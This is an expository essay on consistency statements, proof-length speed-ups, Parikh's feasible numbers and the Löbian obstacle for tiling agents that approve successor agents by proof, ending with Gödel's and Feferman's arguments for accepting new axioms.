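Within about a year, Jean-Yves Girard found a contradiction. Because the type of all types is a type, the collection of all well-founded orderings of types is also a type. We can order this collection by placing one ordering before another if it fits into a proper initial part of the other. The result is also a well-founded ordering, and every well-founded ordering fits into a proper initial part of it. So it fits into a proper initial part of itself, which is impossible. Martin-Löf replaced the type of all types with universes,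 each of which can belong only to a larger universe. Seldin notes that later versions of Martin-Löf's theory and Girard's own systems became the basis of the proof assistants Nuprl and Coq.

### Reinhardt's axiom

In the late 1960s, William Reinhardt proposed an axiom about large cardinals, which are infinite numbers whose existence standard set theory cannot prove. Set theorists define many of them with elementary embeddings. An elementary embedding maps the universe of sets into part of itself so that whatever is true of some sets is also true, within that part, of their images. The closer the part is to the whole universe, the stronger the axiom that such an embedding exists. Reinhardt proposed the natural limit, in which the part is the whole universe and the embedding moves at least one set.

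Kenneth Kunen published a refutation in 1971:

1. Let κ be the first ordinal that j moves. The ordinals below κ stay where they are, while κ and all later ordinals move to places beyond κ or stay beyond it, so κ is not the image of any ordinal.
2. Let λ be the limit of κ, j(κ), j(j(κ)), .... Then j(λ) = λ.
3. By a theorem of Paul Erdős and András Hajnal, which uses the axiom of choice, there is a function f that assigns an ordinal below λ to every infinite sequence α₀, α₁, α₂, ... of ordinals below λ. Any subset of λ with as many members as λ contains sequences to which f assigns every possible value.
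4. Since j is elementary and j(λ) = λ, the function j(f) has the same property. The images of the ordinals below λ form a subset of the required size, so j(f) takes the value κ at some sequence of these images. That sequence is j(s) for some sequence s. So κ = j(f)(j(s)) = j(f(s)), and κ is an image after all.

Kunen refuted Reinhardt's axiom only a few years after it was proposed. Set theorists now use weaker embeddings that his argument does not rule out. Some also study Reinhardt's axiom without the axiom of choice, where the argument does not apply.

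### What these failures imply for Con(T)

None of these additions was a consistency statement or a reflection axiom of the form Pr(φ) → φ. Frege, Quine, Martin-Löf and Reinhardt assumed that certain objects exist, while Church applied logical rules to functions that could take themselves as input. Reinhardt's axiom comes closest to reflection, because set theorists also use that word for the principles that the universe of sets resembles parts of itself, though these principles are not about proofs.

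An axiom that asserts the existence of new objects can make a consistent theory inconsistent, as Basic Law V did. Adding Con(T) to a sound theory T cannot do this, because Con(T) is false only if T is already inconsistent. Such failures show that expert logicians can trust an inconsistent theory, whose consistency statement is false, but not that consistency statements are dangerous in themselves.

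Adding a stronger theory's consistency statement to a weaker theory can make the weaker theory inconsistent. For example, suppose someone in 1933 had added "Church's revised system is consistent" to PA. PA is sound, but it can prove that the contradiction Kleene and Rosser found is derivable in that system, so the extended theory would have been inconsistent. Adding Con(PA) to PA doesn't carry this risk, because if Con(PA) were false, PA would already be inconsistent.

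We can't use these cases to estimate how often new axioms fail, because logicians remember these cases for their failures. Logicians found all of the contradictions within nine years, but others that are harder to find might still be undiscovered.

### Feasible numbers

An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, but the proofs may be too long for anyone to write. Parikh constructed such theories in a 1971 paper on feasibility. The paper opens with Paul Bernays's question about what it means to claim that a number has a decimal numeral when nobody could write that numeral out.

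Parikh added a new predicate to PA, "x is feasible", with these axioms:

- 0 is feasible.
- If x is feasible, so is x + 1.
- Sums and products of feasible numbers are feasible.
- Every number below a feasible number is feasible.
- θ is not feasible, where θ is an expression for some enormous number.

The theory is inconsistent because we can start at 0 and add 1 until we reach θ. *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* (Carbone, 1999) compares the idea to the paradox of the bald man, in which adding one hair never makes a bald man stop being bald, yet a man with enough hair is not bald. Buss notes that the theory does not allow "feasible" in induction axioms. If it did, we could quickly prove from the first two axioms that every number, including θ, is feasible.

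Parikh proved that short proofs in this theory are reliable:

If B does not mention feasibility and has a proof that is short enough relative to the value of θ, then PA proves B.

PA is sound, so B is true. In particular, there is no short proof of 0 = 1. Sazonov's *On Feasible Numbers* discusses the case where θ is a tower of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ twos. Any contradiction then takes far more than 2¹⁰⁰ symbols.

The following argument shows the main idea.

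1. Remove the lemmas from the proof. It now uses the feasibility axioms only in particular instances, such as "if 7 and 8 are feasible, so is 56". Removing lemmas can lengthen a proof by a tower of exponentials, but if θ is large enough, the number of instances is still less than log log θ (with logarithms to base 2).
2. List the thresholds 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, each the square of the one before, up to θ. There are more than log log θ of them.
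3. Choose a threshold c and read "feasible" as "below c". An instance is false only if it leads from numbers below c to a number that is at least c. That number is still less than c², the next threshold, so each instance is false for at most one threshold.
4. There are more thresholds than instances, so for some c every instance is true. Replacing "feasible" with "below c" therefore turns the proof into a PA-proof of B.

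For example, if θ is 2^1,024, there are eleven thresholds, so a contradiction without lemmas must use at least eleven instances. The obvious contradiction uses twelve, adding 1 twice to get from 0 to 2 and then squaring ten times.

### Long contradictions are not always harmless

*The modal logic of arithmetic potentialism and the universal algorithm* (2018) raises the question of whether we can rely on short proofs from an inconsistent theory that has no short contradiction. It describes how a theory can be consistent in one model of arithmetic but inconsistent in a larger one.

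Short proofs in such theories are not always reliable. Let G again be the sentence "this sentence has no PA-proof shorter than a googolplex symbols", which is true and provable in PA, but only with an enormous proof. PA + ¬G is therefore inconsistent. It has no short proof of a contradiction, because such a proof would give a short PA-proof of G. But it proves ¬G, a false statement of arithmetic, in one line.

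In Parikh's theories, the axioms conflict only over the meaning of "feasible", so we can reinterpret that word in any short proof without changing the arithmetic. We can't do this with ¬G, because it is itself a statement of arithmetic.

### How large θ must be

Lemmas allow short proofs that very large numbers are feasible. Carbone proves that 2^(2^(2ⁿ)) is feasible in at most 10n + 7 lines, using the axiom for products only once. The proof starts with the lemma "for every x, if x is feasible, so is x²". Using this lemma twice gives the same statement for x⁴, using that statement twice gives it for x¹⁶, and so on. For n = 10, the proof shows that 2^(2^1,024) is feasible in at most 107 lines, whereas squaring one number at a time takes 1,024 steps.

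More complicated lemmas can prove much larger numbers feasible. Carbone uses a construction of Solovay's to prove, in a number of lines proportional to n, that a tower of about n twos is feasible. If θ were smaller than this tower, a contradiction would follow at once. So θ must grow at least as fast as a tower of exponentials in the length of the proofs we want to rely on, and Parikh's bound is therefore essentially the best possible.

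Carbone also uses a graph to trace how each occurrence of "feasible" in a proof depends on others. Any sufficiently short proof that a large number is feasible has a cycle in its graph, which reflects a lemma being applied repeatedly to its own results. Without cycles, a proof that m is feasible needs at least a constant times log log m lines, about as many as a proof by repeated squaring. Removing the cycles can lengthen a proof by a tower of exponentials.

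### A true conclusion from a false axiom

In Carbone's example, the false axiom about θ gives a short proof of a true inequality. Let p be a large number with a short proof that it is feasible, and let θ be much larger than p.

1. Suppose θ is less than p.
2. Then θ is feasible, because every number below a feasible number is.
3. This contradicts the axiom that θ is not feasible.
4. So θ is at least p.

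The conclusion is true, but the proof uses no information about the size of θ. The same steps would prove that 5 is at least p if we replaced θ with an expression for 5. By Parikh's theorem, PA also proves the true inequality, but Carbone points out that we cannot extract a PA-proof from this argument.

Carbone suggests that the inconsistent theory may therefore have some speed-up over PA, and attributes the shortcut to the axiom about numbers below a feasible number. Carbone finds it plausible that, without this axiom and a similar one about equal numbers, any proof of a statement that does not mention feasibility could be turned into either an arithmetical proof of that statement or a proof of a contradiction, with at most a quadratic increase in the number of lines.

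*Looking from the inside and from the outside* notes that the theory becomes consistent if we replace the axiom about θ with "some number is not feasible". It then has models that contain infinitely large numbers and in which only the ordinary natural numbers are feasible. Dean (2018), in *Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the Sorites*, uses similar models to explain vague words such as "bald" without giving up classical logic or assuming a sharp boundary.

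### Restricting the logic

Parikh's theories need a value of θ far beyond any reasonable limit on feasibility. Sazonov argues that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰, more than the number of electrons in the universe, should not count as feasible. But in Parikh's theory, the axiom "a tower of 1,000 twos is not feasible" leads to a contradiction of feasible length if the proof may use abbreviations.

Sazonov therefore restricts the logic. Proofs must be normal, which roughly means that they can't prove a general lemma and then apply it, and every term must be short enough to write. Sazonov's theory FEAS has symbols for 0, 1, addition and the logarithm to base 2, rounded down. Its main axiom is

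for every y, log log y < 10.

This statement means that every number is less than 2^1,024, which is false of the natural numbers. But a normal proof of a contradiction would have to contain a term for a number at least that large, and with only these symbols, such a term would have at least 2^1,024 symbols. FEAS also proves no more claims that a computation ends than its basic axioms alone do.

Call x a middle number if some non-zero number has a logarithm of at least x. FEAS proves three statements that seem contradictory:

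- 0 is a middle number.
- If x is a middle number, so is x + 1.
- 1,024 is not a middle number.

The second statement holds because doubling a number adds 1 to its base-2 logarithm. In ordinary logic, applying this statement 1,024 times would lead to a contradiction. A normal proof cannot use the statement as a lemma, so it would have to contain a fully written-out sum that doubles in length at each step.

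FEAS also proves that the second statement is false. If we assume the statement instead of proving it, a normal proof may apply it 1,024 times and reach a contradiction. FEAS therefore proves a sentence and its negation, but its rules don't allow us to combine the two proofs and derive every other sentence. Sazonov counts a theory as contradictory only if it proves every sentence.

This protection depends on the vocabulary. If we add a symbol for doubling, a term of about 1,000 symbols can express a number as large as 2^1,024, and FEAS becomes inconsistent even under the restricted rules.

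Strict finitism is the view that mathematics should include only constructions that people can carry out in practice. *Feasible constructivism* (2026) rejects this view as weak to the point of incoherence, and instead calls a construction feasible if a computer can carry it out in polynomial time. By that standard there is no largest feasible number, so adding 1 to a feasible number always gives another feasible number.

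## What does a chain of agents with ever weaker theories pay in proof length?

The theorem prover Milawa installs a new checker only after its current checker has accepted a proof that the new one is reliable. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied a similar arrangement for agents, programs that choose actions. Their agent takes an action only if it can prove in its theory that the action is safe. One possible action is to build a successor agent that follows the same rule. A design "tiles" if an agent can approve a successor of nearly the same design, which can approve another, and so on.

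The parent can't predict each of the successor's actions, since it would then gain little by building the successor. It needs one argument that covers them all. If the successor uses a theory S, the argument is:

1. The successor takes an action a only after finding an S-proof that a is safe.
2. For every a, if S proves that a is safe, then a is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes is safe.

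The parent can establish line 1 by examining the successor's program. Line 2 is uniform reflection for S, restricted to sentences about safety. The argument has a fixed length, perhaps 10,000 symbols. If the successor later takes a million actions and needs a billion symbols to prove each one safe, the parent avoids checking 10¹⁵ symbols of proof.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the successor uses the parent's own theory T. The parent then needs T to prove, for every action a:

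Pr(a is safe) → a is safe

By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe" only for actions that T proves safe. To prove that statement for every action, T would have to prove every action safe, including blowing up the planet. If T also proves that blowing up the planet is unsafe, T is inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* objects that any agent that acts on its proofs must already believe, outside its logic, that the logic is sound. Such an agent can then accept another agent's proof as readily as its own. This works for proofs the agent already has, but a parent has to approve its successor before the successor has found any. If the parent uses its belief in soundness as a premise in that decision, it is in effect reasoning in T plus reflection axioms, a stronger theory than T.

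### What a weaker successor theory saves

The parent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker theory S, for which T proves line 2. Suppose that an action is safe if nothing bad ever happens afterwards, and that a program could calculate what happens at each later step. "a is safe" is then a purely universal sentence, so line 2 follows from Con(S). We can therefore build a chain from these theories:

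- T₀ is PA.
- T₁ is T₀ + Con(T₀).
- T₂ is T₁ + Con(T₁), and so on.

An agent that uses T₂ can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀.

Alternatively, the parent could keep the same theory T for its successor and prove only that T-proofs of at most N symbols are reliable. For theories like these, partial truth definitions give such a proof with length polynomial in N. But the proof needs at least N^ε symbols, for some ε > 0 and all large N. This is because, if T proves some action unsafe, a proof that T has no proof of at most N symbols that the action is safe also gives a lower bound on the length of any contradiction in T, so it is subject to the same bound as proofs of finite consistency statements. With a weaker successor theory, the parent's argument has a fixed length and covers proofs of every length.

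Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests that proof length causes the Löbian obstacle, because a proof of fixed length would have to show that future proofs of any length are trustworthy. Payor marks the claim that this is impossible with "citation needed". Pudlák's lower bound for finite consistency statements supports the claim by showing that the parent's proof must get longer as N grows.

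### What the successor loses

No published work on tiling agents appears to calculate how much longer proofs become as the theories in a descending chain get weaker. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff list agents with limited resources as an unsolved problem. But the speed-up theorems imply several ways in which the proofs get longer.

The successor cannot prove some theorems at all. For example, a machine might check strings of symbols forever and explode if it finds a PA-proof of 0 = 1. Because PA is consistent, the machine is safe to start. An agent that uses T₁ can prove this in a few lines, since Con(PA) is an axiom of T₁, but an agent that uses T₀ can never prove it.

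The successor can still prove some other theorems, but only with much longer proofs. Let f(n) be a tower of n twos, and suppose the machine stops after checking all strings of up to f(n) symbols. Starting it is then safe exactly when Con(T₀, f(n)) is true. Both agents can prove Con(T₀, f(n)). By Pudlák's speed-up theorem, T₁ has a proof with on the order of log n symbols, while for some fixed δ > 0 and all large enough n, every T₀-proof has at least f(n)^δ symbols.

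In a chain of three agents, A₂ uses T₂ and builds A₁, which uses T₁ and builds A₀, which uses T₀. Machine M₀ searches T₀'s proofs of up to f(5) = 2^65,536 symbols for a contradiction, and M₁ does the same for T₁. If δ were 1/10 and the bound already held for n = 5, each agent would need proofs of the following lengths.

| Action | A₂ (using T₂) | A₁ (using T₁) | A₀ (using T₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start M₀ | Short | Short | At least 10^1,973 symbols |
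| Start M₁ | Short | At least 10^1,973 symbols | At least 10^1,973 symbols |

If the short proofs fit within a million symbols and each agent can search that far, A₂ can start both machines, A₁ can start only M₀, and A₀ can start neither. Later agents are no more dangerous than earlier ones, but they reject more harmless actions.

A₀ may need a much longer proof than A₁ to approve M₁. The table gives the same bound for both only because every T₀-proof is also a T₁-proof. T₁ can prove its own finite consistency statements with polynomial-length proofs, but Pudlák conjectures that PA has no polynomial-length proofs of them. If he is right, moving down two levels lengthens the proofs of these statements more than moving down one does.

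The machines are artificial examples, and the theorems do not show that the safety claims an agent would ordinarily encounter have much longer proofs in T₀.

A parent agent whose goal is to make something happen, rather than to avoid harm, needs Σ₁ reflection for its successor's theory. Consistency is not enough, because "the goal is eventually achieved" is a Σ₁ sentence. A successor whose theory lacks this reflection also loses the short proofs that very large numbers exist, such as the numbers in the Paris–Harrington theorem.

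### The end of the chain

An agent that uses T₂ can have only two generations of successors before the chain reaches PA. The chain can continue below PA, because PA proves the consistency of each fragment IΣₙ, which has limited induction. An agent that uses PA could choose IΣ₁₀₀₀ for its successor, which could choose IΣ₉₉₉ for the next, and so on. The first agent can make the chain as long as it likes by choosing a large enough n, but the chain must end if each later agent chooses a smaller n.

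The last agent can still take actions that it proves safe, but it cannot approve a successor by this method. It may not even be able to approve staying switched on, because its future self is a successor with the same theory. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, which summarizes discussions at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop, points out that an agent with a strict safety requirement might therefore destroy itself.

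### Passing on lemmas

A parent can recover some of the lost short proofs by giving its successor extra axioms. T₁ has a short proof that T₀ proves Con(T₀, f(5)), so if A₁ adds Con(T₀, f(5)) to A₀'s axioms, it can prove that A₀'s theorems stay the same. Its argument for approving A₀ still works, and A₀ now has a one-line proof that M₀ is safe. A₁ can even add Con(T₀, f(n)) for every n.

However, other sentences still have short proofs only in T₁. Let T₀′ be T₀ with all these extra axioms. T₁ proves that T₀′ is consistent, because T₀′ has the same theorems as T₀. By Pudlák's theorem, the finite consistency statements Con(T₀′, f(n)) have only very long proofs in T₀′, but they have short proofs in T₁. If we add those statements as axioms too, the longer list has the same problem. By Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's argument, T₁ has speed-up by every computable function over any list of axioms with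 the same theorems as T₀.

### Acting on a proof that a proof exists

*Naturalistic trust among AIs* (Fallenstein, 2013) discusses a proposal by the mathematician Nik Weaver that an agent may take an action if PA proves that the action is safe, or proves that PA proves this, or proves that PA proves that PA proves it, and so on. This is the reflection rule applied to actions. Since PA has a short proof of Pr(Con(PA, f(5))), A₀ could use Weaver's rule to start M₀ without any extra axioms.

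A₁ cannot approve a successor that uses Weaver's rule, even if the successor may rely only on proofs of safety and on proofs that such proofs exist. Suppose PA proved "PA proves that a is safe" for an unsafe action a. PA could also prove by calculation that a is unsafe, and prove that this proof exists. PA would then prove its own inconsistency, which would make T₁ inconsistent. To rule this out, the parent needs Con(T₁), which T₂ has as an axiom and T₁ cannot prove. But a parent that uses T₂ could give its successor T₁ instead of Weaver's rule. For each further "PA proves that" the successor may rely on, the parent's theory must be one level higher.

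Weaver's proposal also helps a single agent reuse its own work. In a problem from the workshop summary, an agent proves a difficult theorem φ and writes it in a notebook without the proof. A week later, the agent can conclude that it once proved φ, so it has Pr(φ), but it can't conclude φ itself and has to find the proof again. If it had written down the proof, it would only have to check the proof. Under Weaver's rule, Pr(φ) is enough for the agent to act on φ.

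The rule helps only if the agent knows how many layers of "PA proves that" there are. Suppose a theorem prover displays a sentence whenever it has a proof of the sentence, a proof that such a proof exists, or a proof with any greater number of layers. An agent that sees the sentence can use it only if the prover also displays the number of layers.

Fallenstein defends this restriction with a story about a mathematician who believes a theorem because her thesis advisor believes it. The advisor heard it from an earlier advisor, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone has checked that the previous advisor reasons correctly, but nobody has proved the theorem. To prevent this, something must decrease at each step back along the chain. In a descending chain of theories this is the strength of the theory, and under Weaver's rule it is the number of layers. An agent that relies on a prover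 displaying 1,584 must report at least 1,585, so tracing the numbers back eventually leads to someone who proved the theorem.

### A chain that does not end

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe an infinite sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂, ..., all containing PA, in which each proves reflection for the next. Besides the axioms of PA, Uₙ has this axiom for every sentence φ:

If n does not code a ZF-proof of a contradiction, then (Uₙ₊₁ proves φ) → φ.

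Uₙ can check the single number n by calculation and so obtain reflection for Uₙ₊₁. Without the condition about ZF, U₀ could prove that raising every index by one turns a U₀-proof into a U₁-proof. Reflection for U₁ would then give reflection for U₀, and by Löb's theorem U₀ would be inconsistent. With the condition, this argument works only if no number codes a contradiction in ZF, which U₀ cannot prove.

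U₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent, because assuming ZF is consistent leads to a contradiction in U₀. So if ZF is consistent, U₀ is unsound. The consistency of U₀ depends on the fact that PA cannot prove Con(ZF), even when extended with a truth predicate and suitable axioms for it.

The U theories are consistent, so any universal statement they prove is true, including claims that nothing bad will ever happen. But they can also prove false claims that something will eventually happen. One result is the procrastination paradox described in the workshop summary. An agent proves that its successor will achieve the goal, so it leaves the task to the successor. Every later agent does the same, and none ever achieves the goal. A modified version, the consistency waterfall, avoids the paradox.

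Although the chain never ends, each successor loses some short proofs. Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, so by Pudlák's theorem Uₙ has short proofs of finite consistency statements for Uₙ₊₁ whose shortest proofs in Uₙ₊₁ are enormous.

### Parametric polymorphism

With parametric polymorphism, another construction from the 2013 work, the parent and successor can use the same theory. The theory, P, adds to PA a symbol κ for an unknown natural number and the following axiom for each formula φ:

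If κ > 0 and P proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

An agent that uses P approves an action if it proves that nothing bad will happen for κ steps. If its successor proves this for its own action, the parent can conclude only that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. But building the successor took one step, so the parent has covered κ steps in total.

If PA is sound, P is consistent for every value of κ. The new axioms are trivially true when κ is 0. If they are true when κ is n, then everything P proves is true for that value, so the axioms are also true when κ is n + 1. We can therefore make κ as large as we like, although the agent can't prove that κ is at least 1.

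Since the parent and successor both use P, the successor loses no theorems or short proofs. But P gives none of the large speed-ups over PA that Con(PA) gives. Replacing κ with 0 throughout a P-proof makes every new axiom trivial, so a P-proof of a sentence that doesn't mention κ becomes a PA-proof of about the same length.

The workshop summary also points out that an agent using P can rely on a copy's future decisions but not on its current one. If a copy has already solved a hard problem, the agent can't just imitate it and must solve the problem itself.

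Other proposals keep the same theory but change what the agent has to prove. In Payor's example, each program must accept a piece of chocolate and decide which programs to accept as successors. A program is "good" if it accepts the chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good. A program that accepts only provably good successors can then prove itself good, because each successor will have its own proof by the time it is accepted. But to conclude that every program in the chain accepts the chocolate, we must assume that the theory is sound, which the programs do not prove. Payor's program also rejects successors that rely on a proof that a proof exists.

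*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) suggests having program X accept program Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X therefore accepts itself. Again, we need to assume that PA is sound to conclude that X never loses.

### An implementation in HOL

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a version of parametric polymorphism, which they call model polymorphism, in the theorem prover HOL4. Their example is an operating system that can replace itself with an updated version but must never overwrite a certain file. If updates are not allowed to change the replacement mechanism, we need to show only once that the proof checker is sound and that its logic proves only truths. If updates can change the mechanism, each new version may have to approve further versions, so the reflection argument must work repeatedly.

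HOL cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that we cannot reach from smaller sets by taking power sets or by combining fewer than that many of them. The assumption provides a model of HOL inside HOL, in which everything HOL proves is true. Their software then connects truth in the model with truth outside it, for any sentence that does not mention the model's universe of sets.

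However, the proofs inside HOL can't use the new assumption. If they assume n nested inaccessible cardinals, the argument that they are reliable must assume n + 1. In a chain of agents built this way, each successor would again have a weaker theory than its predecessor.

To avoid this, Fallenstein and Kumar put the number of cardinals into the sentence that each update must prove. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any updates it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The system installs v only with an HOL-proof of:

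for every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v)

Reflection then gives Safe(t, v), assuming there are t + 1 such cardinals. Installing v uses one update, so this shows that the previous version is safe for t + 1 updates. The extra update offsets the extra cardinal, so the next version can use the same argument.

Every version proves its sentence in ordinary HOL, so later versions do not lose short proofs. But to conclude that the original system is safe for any number of updates, we must assume that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this holds in a model built from standard set theory with a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption. They did not measure how their method affects proof length.

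### A chain that gets stronger

A fixed checker outside the chain can allow later theories to be stronger than earlier ones. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes letting a system change itself only if a small trusted checker accepts a proof about the change. A language model can suggest the changes and proofs, since the checker rejects invalid proofs.

The software project *climber* applies this idea to theories. A language model proposes new axioms with a proof that they are true, and the proof language Lean checks the proof. In one example, the project adds reflection axioms to a theory T₀ of propositional logic, and the new theory proves Con(T₀). T₀ itself does not prove Con(T₀), which is much easier to show than Gödel's second incompleteness theorem because T₀ has no rules for its provability symbol. The project's documentation describes the software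 as a one-step skeleton.

In a longer chain of this kind, each theory could keep the short proofs of the previous one and add new ones. But Lean has to prove each new theory sound, and if Lean is consistent, it can't do this for a theory as strong as its own.

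## Is a shorter proof a reason to believe a new axiom?

Lean, like any other proof checker, can prove that a new axiom is true only by relying on axioms of its own. People therefore have to accept some axioms without proof, and they need other reasons to believe them. Gödel suggested that an axiom's ability to shorten proofs can be such a reason.

### Gödel's argument from success

Gödel suggested this in *What is Cantor's Continuum Problem?* (1947, revised 1964), an essay on a question about infinite sets that the usual axioms of set theory don't settle. He thought some axioms follow from the concept of a set, while others might deserve acceptance only because of their success. He gave most weight to "verifiable" consequences, theorems that mathematicians can also prove without the new axiom. The axiom should make the proofs of these theorems "considerably simpler and easier to discover"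 and allow one proof to replace many.

Gödel's example was analytic number theory, which uses real and complex numbers to prove theorems about whole numbers. In 1896, Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin used complex analysis to prove the prime number theorem, which says roughly how many primes there are up to a given number. The first proof without complex analysis came in 1948, from Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős. Gödel took such agreement between the two kinds of proof as evidence for the axioms of the real numbers, which some mathematicians rejected.

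Gödel set a high standard, requiring an axiom to have many verifiable consequences, shed light on a whole field and provide powerful methods for solving problems. He thought mathematicians would have to accept such an axiom at least as firmly as physicists accept a well-established theory, but he called this only a probable decision about its truth.

Set theory has since provided an example. In 1970, Donald Martin assumed that a very large infinite number, called a measurable cardinal, exists. From this assumption, he proved that one player has a winning strategy in a wide class of infinite games. In 1975, he proved much of this result from the usual axioms alone, but by a harder argument. Paseau describes similar support for a stronger axiom about games in *Mathematical instrumentalism, Gödel's theorem, and inductive evidence*. Several proposed extensions of set theory imply this axiom,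 including some that contradict one another, and it greatly simplifies parts of analysis.

### Can we tell a true axiom from a false one?

Speed-up alone is not evidence for an axiom, because the false axiom ¬Con(PA) also shortens some proofs by more than any computable function. With this axiom, the same three lines prove "PA is inconsistent, or program n eventually halts" for every n, replacing many separate proofs.

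A supporter of Gödel's argument can reply that the evidence comes from checking the theorems. If φ is proved from α before anyone has proved it in T, then φ is a prediction of α. Suppose someone gives α a probability of 0.5 and φ a probability of 0.8. Because α implies φ, finding a T-proof of φ raises the probability of α to 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. If φ was already certain, the probability of α does not change, however short the new proof is. Short proofs help indirectly, by producing more predictions to check.

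This kind of check requires a T-proof that someone can find. The theorems whose proofs shrink the most therefore don't count as verified consequences in Gödel's sense, because their T-proofs are too long to write out. For example, nobody will ever confirm Friedman's sentence K about trees by writing out a PA-proof.

A false axiom also has false consequences, but we can refute only some of them by calculation. The table shows what we can check for four kinds of sentence, assuming the theory contains Robinson arithmetic (Q).

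| Kind of sentence | Example | Can calculation confirm it if true? | Can calculation refute it if false? | If a consistent theory proves it, must it be true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About particular numbers | 91 is prime | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every number passes a mechanical test | Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes | No, only instance by instance | Yes | Yes |
| Some number passes a mechanical test | A certain program eventually halts | Yes | No | No |
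| For every number, some other number passes a test | Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0 | No | No | No |

If calculation refutes a theorem of T + α, then T + α is inconsistent. Checking theorems by calculation therefore never exposes a false axiom that is consistent with T. One such axiom is ¬Con(PA), which we reject because we have other reasons to believe that PA is sound.

Even so, the kinds of proof that an axiom shortens can be informative. ¬Con(PA) gives at most a polynomial speed-up on universal sentences, which have the form "every number passes this mechanical test". To see why, suppose PA + ¬Con(PA) proves a universal sentence π.

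1. PA + ¬π then proves Con(PA).
2. PA + ¬π also proves that PA proves ¬π, because ¬π says that some number fails a test, and PA can confirm any such failure by calculation. So it proves that adding ¬π to PA gives no new theorems.
3. PA + ¬π therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it is inconsistent, so PA proves π.

Each step lengthens the proof only polynomially, so the enormous savings from ¬Con(PA) are on sentences that are not universal, which a consistent theory can prove even when they are false. Con(PA), by contrast, gives at least an exponential saving on finite consistency statements, which are universal.

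An axiom can greatly shorten proofs of universal sentences and still be false. One example is "PA is consistent, but PA + Con(PA) is not", which is consistent with PA. Since it implies Con(PA), it gives all the same short proofs as Con(PA).

*The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (Cheng 2026) argues that PA + Con(PA) and PA + ¬Con(PA) are not equally legitimate, even though both are consistent. It holds that choosing between theories requires further criteria, including success and interpretability strength. One theory interprets another if it can prove all the other's theorems after translating them into its own vocabulary. Solomon Feferman showed that PA interprets PA + ¬Con(PA), but PA does not interpret PA + Con(PA). Con(PA) therefore adds interpretability strength to PA, unlike ¬Con(PA).

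Cheng also argues that our justification for choosing between an arithmetical sentence and its negation depends on how much set theory the sentence requires. Friedman has found arithmetical sentences whose proofs need large cardinal axioms. Deciding these sentences therefore depends on whether large cardinal axioms are justified, which is the kind of question Gödel's argument was meant to settle.

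### Are we already committed to Con(T)?

If accepting T already commits us to Con(T), we can use Con(T) to shorten proofs without having to cite those shorter proofs as evidence for it. Feferman held a view of this kind. *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (Nicolai and Piazza 2019) quotes his description of reflection principles as a way to generate larger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". Walter Dean later named this view the implicit commitment thesis.

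The obvious argument for the implicit commitment thesis is that anyone who accepts T considers its axioms true, and logical rules preserve truth, so everything T proves is true. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, objects that this argument needs a theory of truth. The commitment then follows from T together with that theory, not from T alone.

Brauer instead argues that the reflection axiom Pr(φ) → φ is as certain as T. A statement is mathematically certain for someone who has no mathematical grounds for doubting it. If φ follows from some axioms, any reason to doubt φ is also a reason to doubt the axioms. To doubt the reflection axiom, we would need a plausible scenario in which T proves φ but φ is false. One of T's axioms would then be false too, and we have no reason to think that any of them is.

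This argument covers only theories that are mathematically certain, such as Robinson arithmetic (Q). Brauer doubts that it extends to theories we have weaker justification for. A similar argument would imply that nobody is ever justified in believing an inconsistent theory, since they would then be justified in believing 0 = 1. By this standard, Frege was not justified in believing Basic Law V even before Russell found the contradiction, which seems too strict.

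### Dean's objection

In *Arithmetical Reflection and the Provability of Soundness* (2015), Dean argued that some people have coherent reasons to accept a theory and nothing beyond it. He called a theory epistemically stable if such reasons exist, and gave two examples.

- William Tait identified finitist mathematics with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). A finitist in Tait's sense accepts PRA because it requires only an understanding of finite sequences.
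- Daniel Isaacson argued that PA contains exactly the arithmetical truths that we can perceive from our grasp of the natural numbers. To see that Gödel's unprovable sentence is true, we also need to understand what a PA-proof is and see that PA is consistent.

Reflection would take the finitist too far. Even uniform reflection for elementary arithmetic (EA), a theory weaker than PRA, gives all the induction axioms of PA. The reason is that reflection can turn a separate proof for each number into one general statement:

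1. For each number m, pure logic proves "if φ(0), and φ(x) implies φ(x + 1) for every x, then φ(m)". The obvious proof takes about m steps.
2. EA proves that such a proof exists for every m.
3. Uniform reflection lets us conclude the statement itself for every m, which is the induction axiom for φ.

Nicolai and Piazza add the case of Edward Nelson, who doubted that 2ˣ exists for every x. They show that a theory suited to Nelson's views yields all of PA once we add uniform reflection for pure logic alone, so adding it would commit him to the exponentiation he doubted.

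Brauer replies that the finitist does not accept PRA as a single theory. Tait's finitist can accept each particular definition and proof, but has no general concept of a function and so cannot state what all the axioms of PRA have in common. In response to Isaacson, Brauer concedes that some creature might understand numbers without having the concept of a proof, and could then accept PA without being committed to reflection. People have that concept, so the thesis can still apply to them.

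### Truth without new theorems

Nicolai and Piazza accept Dean's examples but keep a weaker form of the thesis. They argue that accepting a theory T always commits us to a "semantic core", which consists of a truth predicate, the usual axioms for it and the statement that all of T's non-logical axioms are true. Whether we are also committed to Con(T) depends on our reasons for accepting T.

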